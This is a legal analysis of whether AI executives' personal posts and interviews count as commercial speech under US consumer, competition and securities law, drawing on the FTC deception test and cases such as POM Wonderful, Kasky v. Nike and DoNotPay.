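# When informal remarks by AI company leaders count as marketing claims

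## Executive remarks and the laws that may apply to them

An executive remark is a statement that a company leader makes outside formal advertising, such as a post on a personal account, an answer in an interview or a reply to a user. Leaders of AI companies often describe their products in such remarks. United States law has no separate rule for them, so general rules on advertising, sales and investment determine whether a remark counts as a marketing claim, and therefore whether the company must be able to back it up.

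Suppose a company releases an AI bookkeeping agent, and its chief executive writes on a personal social media account: "It closes your books every month by itself. You don't need an accountant for this any more." On its website, the company offers only help with bookkeeping, and its terms of service warn that the output may contain errors. Several thousand small firms subscribe, then find they need an accountant every month to correct the agent's work. They want their money back. A rival that sells accounting software has lost customers, and people who bought the company's shares after the post have lost money. All of them can cite the same post, but they would bring their claims under different laws and have to prove different things.

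The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has already acted on a claim much like this one. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the agency's action against DoNotPay over claims that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. The case is harder when the claim appears only on the chief executive's own account.

### Kinds of remark

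A launch post is the closest to an advertisement, because it appears on the day the product goes on sale, names the product and often links to the page where readers can buy it. A reply to a user may be even closer to a sale, since someone who asks whether the agent can handle payroll is probably deciding whether to buy it, though few other people may see the answer. The law firm Orrick, in *What can I say publicly about our use of AI?*, advises companies to have a reasonable basis for most statements they make to outsiders, even to a single potential partner or investor. This is a law firm's advice rather than a court ruling, but it would be unwise to assume that a remark is safe because few people see it.

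Podcasts and press interviews can mix promotion with other subjects. The interviewer picks the questions, and a two-hour conversation can cover the founder's childhood, the future of work and the product's price. On an earnings call, the leader addresses investors and analysts, although customers can read the transcript. Testimony to a legislature is usually about policy and is furthest from a sale, unless the company later uses a clip of it in a promotional video. The setting alone does not determine whether a remark is a marketing claim, because a podcast answer can contain a sales pitch and a launch post can include speculation about the economy.

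What the leader says matters at least as much. "It closes your books every month by itself" describes a present ability, which anyone with a set of books can test. "By next year it will do your taxes" is a prediction, which nobody can prove false on the day it is posted. A statement that the product makes half as many mistakes as a named competitor's software is a comparison, which gives the competitor its own reason to complain. "AI will do most office work within five years" is a general claim about AI that names no product. It may be a contribution to public debate, but readers who see it in a launch post may well think it describes the product being sold. Posts often combine several of these claims, so lawyers have to analyze them sentence by sentence.

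### Four bodies of law

The FTC enforces the FTC Act, which protects consumers; buyers and competitors cannot sue under it. Section 5 of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". That wording does not limit the ban to advertisements. The section covers both persons and corporations, so the FTC can proceed against a chief executive as well as the company. It also covers dealings with buyers abroad where material conduct takes place in the United States, which matters for posts that can be read worldwide.

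Section 12, the U.S. Code's *Dissemination of false advertisements* provision, is narrower than Section 5. It bans false advertisements, spread "by any means", that are likely to induce people to buy food, drugs, devices, services or cosmetics. Congress added services to the list in 1994, and a subscription to an AI agent easily qualifies as one. Every breach of Section 12 also breaches Section 5, but the reverse is not true. The FTC can therefore challenge a personal post under Section 5 without first establishing that the post is an advertisement.

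The FTC also counts business customers as consumers. In August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). The buyers of a marketing service are businesses, like the small firms in the bookkeeping example.

The FTC's power over speech extends only to commercial speech, meaning speech that promotes a product or proposes a sale. The FTC (2016) wrote this limit into an enforcement policy. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing from a technology policy think tank, quotes the agency's 2023 acknowledgment that its "jurisdiction is limited to commercial speech". Whether an executive's remark counts as commercial speech is often the main dispute, since a leader's account may carry both product news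 and political opinion.

State consumer protection statutes also protect buyers. State attorneys general enforce them, and in most states buyers can sue for themselves, often as a class. Many of these statutes follow the FTC Act, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research center, notes in its 2026 comments to the FTC that courts generally let them operate alongside the Act. The statutes differ most on whether buyers must show that they relied on the statement. The bookkeeping company's customers would probably start with these statutes, because they can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

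The Lanham Act is mainly a law for competitors. Section 43(a), which the U.S. Code titles *False designations of origin, false descriptions, and dilution forbidden*, lets a business sue over "commercial advertising or promotion" that misrepresents the speaker's own goods or someone else's. The statute's text covers any person likely to suffer damage, but courts require a commercial interest, which excludes ordinary buyers. According to the handbook chapter *Private Remedies for False or Misleading Advertising*, courts generally require a false or misleading statement of fact that deceives, or is likely to deceive, a substantial segment of its audience. The statement must also bear on the decision to buy, concern goods in interstate commerce and cause injury. The rival software maker would therefore have to link its lost customers to the post and show that the post was advertising or promotion.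 A single reply to one user may be too limited to count as either.

Securities law protects investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces it, and people who bought or sold a company's securities can also sue over false statements that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. A remark can create liability without promoting a product, because a boast about the company's technology can move the share price even if no customer reads it. The rules also apply to private companies raising money. However, most securities fraud claims require scienter, which means intent to deceive or serious recklessness, while consumer law generally does not.

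### The FTC's test for deception

The definition of deception that matters most for executive remarks comes from the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), an October 1983 letter telling a congressional committee how the agency would interpret the term in Section 5. Two commissioners dissented, but the definition has lasted. A federal appeals court cited the letter with approval in 1992, according to an outline of the law by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2025), and the treatise chapter *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* presents it as the modern view of the subject. Under the letter, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions.

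- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The representation can be express or implied, and the FTC lists false oral statements alongside written ones, so a leader's spoken claims on a podcast are not exempt. An omission counts when the missing information would have kept a statement from misleading. For example, a chief executive who posts a video of an AI agent closing a set of books without disclosing that an accountant corrected it between takes could fail the test, even if everything the executive says is true.

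Under this test, a seller is liable only for misunderstandings that are reasonable. The Commission gives the example of Danish pastry. A few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio is not liable for their mistake. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, however, and if a remark has more than one reasonable meaning, the seller is liable for the false one. The intended audience also matters. Software engineers reading a technical post may know that "autonomous" usually comes with conditions, but a hardware store owner may not.

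The Commission also said that it would examine a case closely before bringing it if the goods were cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, since a seller who lies about such goods loses repeat customers. An AI subscription may be cheap, but it is not always easy to judge. For example, a small firm that uses one for bookkeeping might learn of errors only when the tax authority finds them.

The Commission presumes that express claims are material, meaning that they matter to buyers, and it generally presumes the same of claims about a product's purpose, efficacy or cost. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence, but that would be hard in the bookkeeping case because the post was about the product's sole purpose.

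The FTC's test for deception does not require intent, so a chief executive's sincere belief that the agent could close the books is no defense. This matters in an industry whose leaders are often enthusiasts. Common-law fraud is much harder to prove. ICLE lists its usual elements as a material misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false or misleading, intent to make the other person rely on it, justifiable reliance and injury. Bad faith still generally makes a company's position worse under the FTC's test. The Commission presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it, presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew it was false, and can act against an opinion that the speaker did not honestly hold. For some civil penalties, the U.S. Code also requires actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances.

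In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy that called a company's motives for deceiving consumers "irrelevant". Szóka and colleagues replied that the FTC has no jurisdiction over speech at all without proof of an economic motive. Both sides have a point, because they mean different motives. The first question is whether the speech was commercial, and the company's reason for speaking may help answer it. The deception test comes later, and the company's reason for misleading people is not part of it.

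The FTC also does not have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, as Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes in its comments on the proposal. Under the 1983 letter, the test is whether a practice is likely to mislead. In principle, the FTC could therefore act on the bookkeeping post the day after it appeared.

### Net impression

The Commission judges a message by its net impression, the overall meaning a reasonable person takes from it. The standard example is the label on Listerine mouthwash, which read "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" and, directly below, recommended the product for colds and the sore throats they cause. The Commission found that the two statements together implied that Listerine could cure or prevent colds by killing germs, although no sentence on the label said so.

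Social media posts can mislead in much the same way. A chief executive might write that the agent passed an accounting exam, then say in the next post of the thread that small firms spend too much on accountants. Even if both statements are true, a reader could conclude that the agent can replace an accountant.

Net impression also determines how much careful wording on a website or in the terms of service protects a company. The FTC says that accurate text may not cure a false headline, and that a company may break the law if it uses deception to make first contact with a buyer, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. ICLE is more sympathetic to AI companies. It points out that the major providers warn users plainly about errors (OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%") and doubts that broad claims about accuracy could outweigh such specific warnings. This argument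 is persuasive for broad claims but less so for a promise that the product will do a particular job unaided, because a reader can accept that software makes occasional mistakes and still expect it to close the books at the end of the month.

The FTC is now applying the same test to AI. In April, Koenig's *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (2026) reported that Chairman Andrew Ferguson had told lawmakers the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims. The FTC's July proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applies Section 5 to companies that market AI systems. It covers undisclosed steering of a system's answers away from accuracy, but not ordinary errors. PPC Land reports that the FTC cites phrases such as Anthropic's "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's "truth-seeking AI companion"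 as evidence of what companies have promised. Those phrases are product marketing, and how the agency would treat the same words on a founder's personal account is a separate question. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), a note by advertising lawyers, says that such a policy statement creates no new legal obligations.

### The order of the questions

A consumer case about an executive remark depends on five legal questions, best taken in this order. Securities cases share some of these questions, but they also require scienter and concern investors instead of buyers.

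1. **Is the remark commercial speech?** The bookkeeping post promotes a product that readers can buy that day. A podcast forecast about the future of accountancy might not, and if it does not, the FTC has no case.
2. **Is it the company's?** The chief executive used a personal account, so someone who wants to hold the company liable has to tie the post to the company.
3. **Does it state a fact?** "Closes your books every month by itself" is something a buyer can check. "The best colleague you'll ever have" is probably puffery, praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.
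4. **Was there proof?** A company that makes an objective claim about its product needs substantiation, which is evidence it already holds when it makes the claim.
5. **Did the remark reach buyers and matter to them?** The FTC can often presume that it mattered. Customers who sue as a class have more to do, and a post that few of them ever saw may be of little use to them.

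## When a remark is commercial speech

To challenge the bookkeeping post, the FTC would have to show that it was commercial speech. Customers who sued under a state consumer law would probably face the same question, because the company could raise the First Amendment as a defense. A court can decide the case on this question before considering whether the agent works.

### False speech and the First Amendment

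The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech. The defendant in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, which was a crime under a federal law called the Stolen Valor Act. Six Supreme Court justices held that the law was unconstitutional. They disagreed about the reasons, but none accepted that the government may punish a statement simply because it is false. The lead opinion distinguished this kind of lie from fraud, in which a speaker lies to get money or something else of value.

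Courts tolerate some error in public debate because people who could be sued over every mistake would also keep quiet about things that are true. False statements of fact have no constitutional value in themselves, as Justice Kennard wrote in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002), a California Supreme Court decision about Nike's defense of its factories.

Commercial speech gets less constitutional protection than most other speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a New York ban on advertising that promoted the use of electricity. A court first asks whether the speech concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. If so, the government needs a substantial interest in restricting it, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. The Court later relaxed the last requirement to a reasonable fit between the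 goal and the means. Nobody claimed that the electricity advertising was misleading, and the Court struck down the ban because it went too far. The government can prohibit misleading commercial speech without meeting the rest of the test.

Suppose the bookkeeping company's chief executive wrongly claims in a newspaper essay that accountants make more mistakes than AI systems do. The FTC can do nothing about the error if the essay contributes to a debate about licensing accountants, but it can ask what evidence the company had if the same sentence appears in a sales pitch for the agent.

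Kennard used the Supreme Court's decisions to identify three reasons for the difference. Sellers can check claims about their own products more easily than a journalist can check a story. They also want to make money, so regulation is unlikely to silence them. And because governments may regulate sales to protect buyers, they may also regulate the speech that goes with a sale. All three reasons fit the bookkeeping post. For example, the company can check its claim by running its agent on real accounts and counting how often a person has to step in. The reasons fit a forecast about AI in 2030 less well, because the chief executive cannot check it any better than readers can.

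### Bolger and R.J. Reynolds

The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, such as a price list. Few executive remarks are that simple, and the speech in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) wasn't either. Youngs made contraceptives and wanted to mail advertisements and informational pamphlets. An 1873 federal law prohibited such mailings, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. One pamphlet discussed condoms in general, not the company's own brands.

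The Supreme Court classified the pamphlets as commercial speech because of three factors: Youngs conceded that they were advertisements, they referred to a product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. The Court held that no single factor was enough, since people also buy advertising space for political messages, for example, but that the three together strongly supported the classification. It added that speech might be commercial even if one of the factors was missing.

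Two other points in *Bolger* matter for AI companies. A company with enough control of a market may be able to promote its product without naming it, because most buyers who want the product will go to that company anyway. And a seller cannot protect false product information by attaching it to a public issue. The pamphlets were commercial, but Youngs still won the case because the First Amendment substantially protects honest sales pitches, and the Court found that the mailing ban violated it.

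The FTC set out a longer list of factors in its 1988 order in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*. In March 1985, Reynolds had placed a piece called "Of Cigarettes and Science" in newspapers and magazines. It discussed a federally funded trial of more than 12,000 men at high risk of heart disease. Half of them received treatment that reduced their smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but after ten years the groups showed no statistically significant difference in deaths from heart disease. Reynolds wrote that it did not claim the study proved smoking harmless. It said it was objecting that scientists held research on cigarettes to a different standard.

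The FTC alleged that Reynolds had misrepresented the study. An administrative law judge, who hears such cases before the commissioners do, called the piece an editorial and dismissed the complaint. The Commission reversed him and drew five characteristics of commercial speech from the Supreme Court's decisions:

1. The content promotes demand for a product or service.
2. The speech refers to a specific product or service.
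3. It gives information about the product's attributes, such as its type, price, quality or health effects.
4. The means of publication are typical of advertising, for example because the speaker paid for the space.
5. The speaker has an economic or commercial motive.

The Commission thought an important consideration was whether the speech was promotional, meaning that it sought to increase the speaker's sales by affecting what people buy, rather than addressing them as voters. Its example of speech to voters was the inserts about nuclear power that Consolidated Edison had put in its customers' bills. The Supreme Court gave the inserts full protection in a case about the same New York regulator as *Central Hudson*, decided on the same day. An electricity company could therefore face different rules for urging people to use more electricity and for arguing about how the country should generate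 it.

The Commission also said its lawyers could consider evidence beyond the text, such as whether the piece ran in advertising or editorial space, whether Reynolds aimed it at consumers or legislators, what message the company meant to convey, and whether it had tested the text on focus groups. Chairman Daniel Oliver dissented. He wrote that the agency's authority covered "the hawking of wares, not the hawking of ideas", and he thought the text alone showed that Reynolds was commenting directly on a public debate. He considered an inquiry into the company's intent irrelevant.

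The five factors come from the Reynolds case, but the Commission never decided whether the Reynolds piece was commercial speech. It sent the case back for more evidence, and the company settled before anyone finished applying the factors. According to The Scientist's *FTC Action Requires Firms To Report Research Fairly In Ads*, Reynolds conceded no errors but agreed not to misrepresent studies of smoking and heart disease in future advertisements. The Commission later overstated the 1988 order by describing it as a holding that the piece was deceptive commercial speech.

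### The POM Wonderful interviews

The FTC came closer to a ruling on executive remarks in its case against POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice and supplements. The agency's lawyers challenged 43 items, mostly advertisements and web pages, and alleged that POM had claimed without adequate proof that its products treated or prevented heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Four of the items were interviews with people who ran the company.

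Lynda Resnick, POM Wonderful's co-owner and chief marketer, gave three of the interviews. In November 2008 she appeared on *The Martha Stewart Show* with recipes for a "POMtini" cocktail and Thanksgiving stuffing. In February 2009 she shared marketing ideas on *The Early Show*, and in March *Newsweek* interviewed her about the economy, her business and her new book. Matthew Tupper, the company's president, had discussed the popularity of pomegranates on Fox Business in June 2008. Much of this was ordinary media chat, but Resnick also told *Newsweek* that the juice was "40 percent as effective as Viagra", according to Pink Sheet's *POM Wonderful Says Interviews Fall Outside FTC Advertising Scope*.

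POM argued that the interviews were not advertising, so the FTC Act did not cover them. It cited *FTC v. Koch*, a 1953 appeals court decision that the Act did not cover a doctor's speech to a medical college in Quebec or a book made up mainly of opinion. The agency's lawyers replied that neither Section 5 nor Section 12 was limited to paid advertising. They argued that only the statute itself and the constitutional rules on commercial speech limited the FTC's power over such remarks. But they did not challenge a public talk Resnick gave at the University of Southern California about finding hidden value in a business.

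Chief Administrative Law Judge Michael Chappell sided with POM on this point in the FTC's *Initial Decision* (2012). The Act does not define "advertisement", so he took a definition from *R.J. Reynolds*: a paid notice or announcement that is published or broadcast. The agency had no evidence that POM had paid for the interviews, and independent media companies had conducted them. Chappell contrasted them with the radio program in an earlier FTC case, *Daniel Chapter One*, where the sellers had founded and funded the network, hosted the program and controlled its content. He also noted that the agency's lawyers had cited no case in which the Commission based a Section 12 charge on statements the seller had neither paid for nor sponsored.

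Chappell decided that the interviews were not advertisements, so he did not ask whether they were commercial speech or what claims they contained. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Administrative Judge in FTC versus POM Wonderful Lowers the Bar*, called this one of the more striking parts of his decision. It said the FTC might review the point because the agency was then working on social media marketing and endorsements, which companies often do not pay for in the usual way.

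Both sides appealed. The agency's lawyers wanted the Commission to find that the interviews contained deceptive claims. POM argued in its July 2012 answering brief that its executives' media appearances were not commercial speech, Pink Sheet reported.

The Commission gave neither side what it wanted. Commissioner Ohlhausen (2013), in *Opinion of the Commission*, wrote that an interview can create liability without being an advertisement, because Section 5 covers deceptive commercial speech more broadly. Chappell therefore should not have ended his analysis when he found no payment. Ohlhausen also warned that the *R.J. Reynolds* factors might apply differently outside advertising. The remarks by POM's executives were part of much longer interviews. The interviewers had some control over what the executives said, because they chose the questions, and may have had aims unrelated to selling juice.

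The record did not show how the interviews came about, who arranged them, whether POM paid for them, or whether POM had any understanding with the media companies about their content. Ohlhausen wrote that the Commission did not necessarily need all of these facts and could weigh them on a sliding scale, but that it could not make an informed decision with none of them. The Commission also had little need to rely on the interviews, because it had already found that 36 of POM's advertisements made health claims without a reasonable basis, so it declined to base liability on them.

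The decision did not settle whether unpaid interviews are commercial speech, so companies and the FTC can still argue either side. The law professor Tushnet (2013) likewise read it as a finding that there was not enough evidence about the circumstances. The decision does indicate what evidence the agency's lawyers would look for in a future case. If an AI company's publicist offered its chief executive to a podcast for launch week, agreed the topics with the host and bought advertising on the same show, the emails between publicist and host could supply much of what was missing in POM's case. The D.C. Circuit did not settle the question either. It largely upheld the Commission's order in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), but the order did not depend on the interviews.

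POM also raised a constitutional defense that an AI company could easily use. It argued that an advertisement made up of accurate, verifiable facts could at most be "potentially misleading", in which case the government may have to accept a disclaimer instead of a ban. The Commission rejected this because POM's advertisements had left out material facts. POM had publicized favorable studies while delaying publication of a larger one with inconsistent results, and consumers had no way to discover this. The Commission also held that it could find an advertisement misleading without a consumer survey if the claim was reasonably clear.

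The FTC kept pursuing unpaid appearances after the POM decision. *The FTC Pressures Press Interactions, Defies Commercial Speech Doctrine* (2015) describes an FTC allegation that a health commentator's unpaid appearance on *The Dr. Oz Show* was commercial speech. The note is critical of the FTC and was written by a lawyer who advises companies on advertising. The lawyer argues that the FTC was ignoring a Supreme Court rule that commercial speech receives full protection when it is "inextricably intertwined" with protected speech. Courts in private false advertising cases had used that rule to protect statements to journalists. When a taxi cooperative sued Uber over its safety claims, a federal court in California let the case proceed over statements on Uber's website and blog, but not over what its representatives had told reporters. The court would not separate those statements from the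 reporters' coverage, which was about a matter of public concern.

### Kasky v. Nike

California's highest court took a different approach in a case about a company answering its critics. In 1996 and 1997, news reports alleged that factories making Nike products in Asia underpaid their workers, made them work illegal overtime and exposed them to toxic chemicals. Nike responded with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage and received free meals and health care. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that the statements were false and that Nike had made them to protect its sales.

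Two lower courts dismissed the case. According to FIRE's *Nike, Inc., et al. v. Marc Kasky*, the Court of Appeal reasoned that a campaign about a company's image was different from product advertising and formed part of a public dialogue. The California Supreme Court reversed, four to three. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume that Kasky's allegations were true, and it never decided whether Nike had said anything false.

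For cases about false advertising and similar deception, the majority adopted a test with three elements. The speaker is in business or acting for a business. The intended audience is actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters and reviewers who are likely to repeat the message to them. The content is factual claims about the speaker's own products, services or operations, made to promote sales. Kennard, who wrote the majority opinion, held that the speech did not have to be in the form of an advertisement.

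Nike met all three elements. Its letters to university athletic departments went directly to customers who buy a lot of shoes. The press releases and letters to editors addressed the general public, but one letter from Nike's director of communications encouraged shoppers to remember the company's factory record "during the shopping season". The factual claims concerned wages and conditions that Nike could check.

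The part of the test about a company's operations covers more than product performance, because Kennard included statements about how a company makes its products and who makes them. An AI executive who says that the contractors labeling the company's training data earn a living wage would be in almost the same position as Nike. Claims about how the company tests its models, or whether it trains them on customers' files, could also qualify if the executive makes them to win or keep customers.

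Nike had mixed its factual claims with opinions about globalization, and the majority separated the two, leaving only the opinions fully protected. Kennard rejected the argument that they were inextricably intertwined, because no law or practical necessity had forced Nike to combine them. The critical note on the FTC's interview cases similarly concedes that a company that chooses to mix product information with public debate probably cannot use the rule.

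Justice Chin, joined by Justice Baxter, objected that the decision handicapped one side of a public argument, because Nike's critics could accuse it of "slavery" with full First Amendment protection while Nike risked lawsuits over any factual error in its reply. He also relied on an older U.S. Supreme Court case about Virginia's attempt to ban a newspaper advertisement for legal abortions in New York, stressing that the advertisement had carried information of public interest as well as an offer. Justice Brown dissented separately, arguing that the majority wrongly assumed that false or misleading commercial speech could never be speech about a public issue.

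Kennard replied that commercial speech often concerns public issues, and that it has less protection because sellers can check their facts and have a financial reason to keep talking. She accepted that the rules depend on who is speaking. A magazine that gets the facts wrong in a review of loudspeakers has strong protection that the company selling them lacks. In her view, that difference came from the Supreme Court's doctrine, not from her own court.

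The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it. *Kasky* therefore remains the law in California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, but federal courts and other states do not have to follow it. California judges still use it. Syfert's citation database entry, *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.*, lists a 2025 appeals decision involving McDonald's that discusses the case.

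### Applying the factors to a post

A chief executive who posts on their own account chooses the subject, the words and the time of publication. This avoids the main difficulty in the POM case, which is that an interviewer may have separate aims and an editor may cut a qualification. The closest comparison in Chappell's decision is the radio program that the sellers in *Daniel Chapter One* ran themselves. In the Uber case, it is the company blog, which the court allowed the taxi cooperative to challenge.

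The post "It closes your books every month by itself. You don't need an accountant for this any more" fairly clearly meets four of the five *R.J. Reynolds* factors. It promotes demand for the agent, refers to a specific product, describes what the product does and comes from someone who profits when people subscribe. The means of publication are less typical of advertising, because posting is free and the account also carries the executive's other opinions. Under Chappell's definition, the post would be an advertisement only if the company had paid for it, perhaps by buying wider distribution from the platform. The Commission reads Section 5 as making payment one consideration among several. Under *Kasky*, the post is even easier to classify as commercial speech, because a seller is making a factual claim about its own product to potential customers.

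The company might answer that the chief executive wrote the post on impulse and was not trying to sell anything. The kinds of evidence the Commission listed in *R.J. Reynolds* would help test this. The FTC could ask whether the marketing team had drafted or scheduled the post, whether it linked to the sign-up page, and whether the company tracked new subscriptions afterward. Even if every answer was no, the post would probably still be commercial speech, because it tells readers they can stop paying an accountant and use the product instead. Such evidence matters more when the wording is ambiguous.

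Posts that mix a product claim with a political opinion are harder to classify. Suppose the chief executive writes, "Congress should stop making small firms pay for accountants. Our agent already does the job without one." The first sentence is an opinion about legislation and has full protection. The second is a factual claim about a product on sale. *Bolger* and *Kasky* suggest that the second sentence does not gain protection from the first, and nothing forced the executive to combine them. But the product claim is also evidence for the political argument, so the two are harder to separate than Nike's wage figures were from its views on globalization. A judge who agreed with Oliver or Chin could treat the whole post as a contribution to public debate. The FTC probably has the stronger argument in California, but the result is less certain elsewhere.

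If the executive writes only that "AI agents now close the books better than accountants do", without naming a product, the post looks more like commentary than promotion when the company is small and has many rivals. Under the point about market control in *Bolger*, it could be promotion if the company sells most of the bookkeeping agents in use, since readers who believe the claim will mostly buy from it. The context could also make it promotion, for example if the post is the third in a thread that began by announcing the product.

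A reply to a critic can also be commercial speech. An accountant might complain publicly that the agent ruined a client's tax return, and the chief executive might reply that it has never made such an error. Nike was also responding to accusations, and Kennard held that this made no difference. She cited a 1977 federal appeals decision on egg producers who had placed advertisements denying that there was scientific evidence linking eggs to heart disease. The producers were trying to counter what the FTC called "anti-cholesterol attacks on eggs", but the court still treated their statements as commercial speech. In *Kasky*, Kennard offered no view on whether a false statement about a competitor's product, a common type of post, would be commercial speech.

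Whether a remark about safety is commercial speech may depend on its intended audience. If a chief executive tells legislators that the company tests every model for months before releasing it, the remark looks like an argument about regulation, but it looks like a sales claim in a post urging hospitals to choose the company's product because it is safer. A public post can reach both groups, so a court would have to work out whom the executive was trying to persuade and of what.

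### Rulings since 2020

No court appears to have directly decided since 2020 whether a chief executive's post about a product is commercial speech. The best-known recent ruling on an executive's post concerns employees rather than customers. In 2018 Elon Musk implied in a tweet that Tesla workers would lose their stock options if they joined a union, and the National Labor Relations Board ordered him to delete it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the order was wrong (McGill, 2024). It held by nine votes to eight that Musk's tweets were constitutionally protected speech and that deleting private citizens' speech was not a traditional remedy in American law, according to HR Dive.

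The decision is of limited use to an AI company. Mondaq's *5th Circuit Rules That NLRB Erred in Ordering Musk to Delete* notes that the court did not decide whether Musk's tweet had broken labor law. Musk was also addressing workers about a union, not trying to sell them a car, so the ruling does not show how the court would treat a false claim about what a car can do. An executive could cite the ruling against an order to delete a post, but would have to explain why the protection for Musk's speech extends to a misleading sales claim.

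Other recent rulings still use different definitions of commercial speech. In April 2025, the Fifth Circuit (2025) reviewed an injunction against speech by the organization HonorSociety and wrote that commercial speech at its core does no more than propose a transaction. Many executive posts do more than that. A federal court in New York used a broader definition in a case about a law requiring social media platforms to disclose their moderation policies. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies*, the court's approach includes the three *Bolger* factors and allows speech to be commercial even when it proposes no transaction. A post that combines a product claim with an argument about AI policy would probably have a better chance of full protection in a court that stayed close to the core definition.

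### Would liability chill public debate?

The strongest objection to treating executives' posts as commercial speech is that the public would lose information it needs. Leaders of AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and governments are deciding how to regulate those systems. If any factual mistake in a post could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would review every post, and many executives would say less. The dissenters in *Kasky* would add that critics would not face the same risk for their own mistakes. For example, an opponent could write that the bookkeeping agent is useless, but the chief executive would have to consult lawyers before disagreeing.

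Defenders of the restriction reply that it applies only to misleading factual claims that a seller makes to promote its business, and leaves the executive free to argue for or against any law. Kennard thought that if the rules made Nike check its facts more carefully, they would be serving their purpose. The FTC notes that it examines particular statements after publication, as it did with POM's advertisements, and does not ban a whole category of speech or approve wording in advance.

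This reply is convincing for the bookkeeping post. The company wants subscribers, so it will keep talking about the agent, and it can check whether the agent closes the books unaided before saying so. The reply is weaker when the executive discusses something nobody can yet measure well, such as whether a model understands what it reads or how it will behave once millions of people use it. A company may know little more about such questions than outside researchers do, and the public gains from hearing its honest guesses. Kennard's reasoning depends on the seller's ability to check the facts, so courts have a reason to be more careful with such remarks, even those posted on the same account as the sales pitch.

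## How a leader's words become the company's claim

Even if the bookkeeping post is commercial speech, the company can argue that its chief executive was speaking privately. Anyone who wants to hold the company liable must then connect the post to the company, which they can do by showing that the executive had authority to speak for it, that it adopted the remark by republishing it, or that the executive's account served as one of its sales channels. Any one of these is enough, and they often overlap.

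### Authority to speak for the company

Under ordinary agency law, a company is responsible for what people say on its behalf if it has authorized them to speak, or if it has led outsiders to reasonably believe that it has. Lawyers call the second kind of authority apparent authority. A junior engineer who praises the bookkeeping agent at a party probably has neither kind. A chief executive talking about the product usually has both, even if the board hasn't approved each statement, because describing the product to customers and journalists is part of the job.

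A leader's remark is more clearly the company's when it uses "we" or "our agent," or when it announces a price or release date, since only the company can set these. An executive who recommends a restaurant is not speaking for the company, because the subject is unrelated to its business.

*Caveat Employer*, by the employment law firm Littler, warned that under an earlier version of the FTC's endorsement guidelines, employers could face liability even for employee remarks they had not authorized or ratified. The agency's current advice is more forgiving about ordinary staff. FTC staff say it would be unreasonable to expect a company with several thousand employees to monitor everything they post. When a review platform asked about well-meaning "rogue" employees who arrange fake reviews, the Commission replied that liability would depend on the facts and that companies should watch for red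 flags. This leniency offers little help when a chief executive makes unauthorized remarks, because a company can hardly claim that it had no way of knowing what its own head was posting.

### The interviews on DoNotPay's website

Adoption is often easier to prove than authority, because the evidence is on the company's own pages. The best AI example is the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, issued in January 2025. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot service that produced demand letters, small claims filings and other legal documents, and called it "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the service did not work like a human lawyer and that the company had never tested whether it did. DoNotPay settled, so no judge ruled on the allegations.

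DoNotPay was the only respondent, and the FTC did not name its founder and chief executive, Joshua Browder, but it did use his words. Paragraph 12 of the complaint cites the chief executive's statements that DoNotPay aimed to act as a "general counsel for the consumer" and wanted AI to replace the legal industry. The FTC took these from videos on the company's website, including an interview on *The Daily Show*, a satirical television news program. Paragraph 13 cites a Bloomberg interview, also posted on the site, for the claim that the service "fights companies and the government across two hundred areas of the law". The FTC attributed this claim to the company without identifying the speaker.

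In the POM Wonderful case, the Commission declined to base liability on executives' interviews because it did not know who had arranged them or on what terms. Those facts matter less once a company puts an interview on its own website. DoNotPay chose to show the interviews to potential subscribers, whatever the interviewers' aims, by embedding the videos in its "about" page alongside the "World's First Robot Lawyer" slogan and a box for visitors' email addresses.

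The complaint does not establish that the interviews alone would have been enough to support either of its two counts. In the first, the FTC alleges that DoNotPay claimed its technology operated like a human lawyer. The second concerns a tool that supposedly scanned a business's website for legal violations using only an email address, along with features that were not available. The FTC had more direct evidence for both counts, such as web pages promising "ironclad" demand letters. Stating a goal of replacing the legal industry is also different from claiming that the product can already do so. Still, the interviews helped show the company's overall message, and the FTC treated them as part of its marketing.

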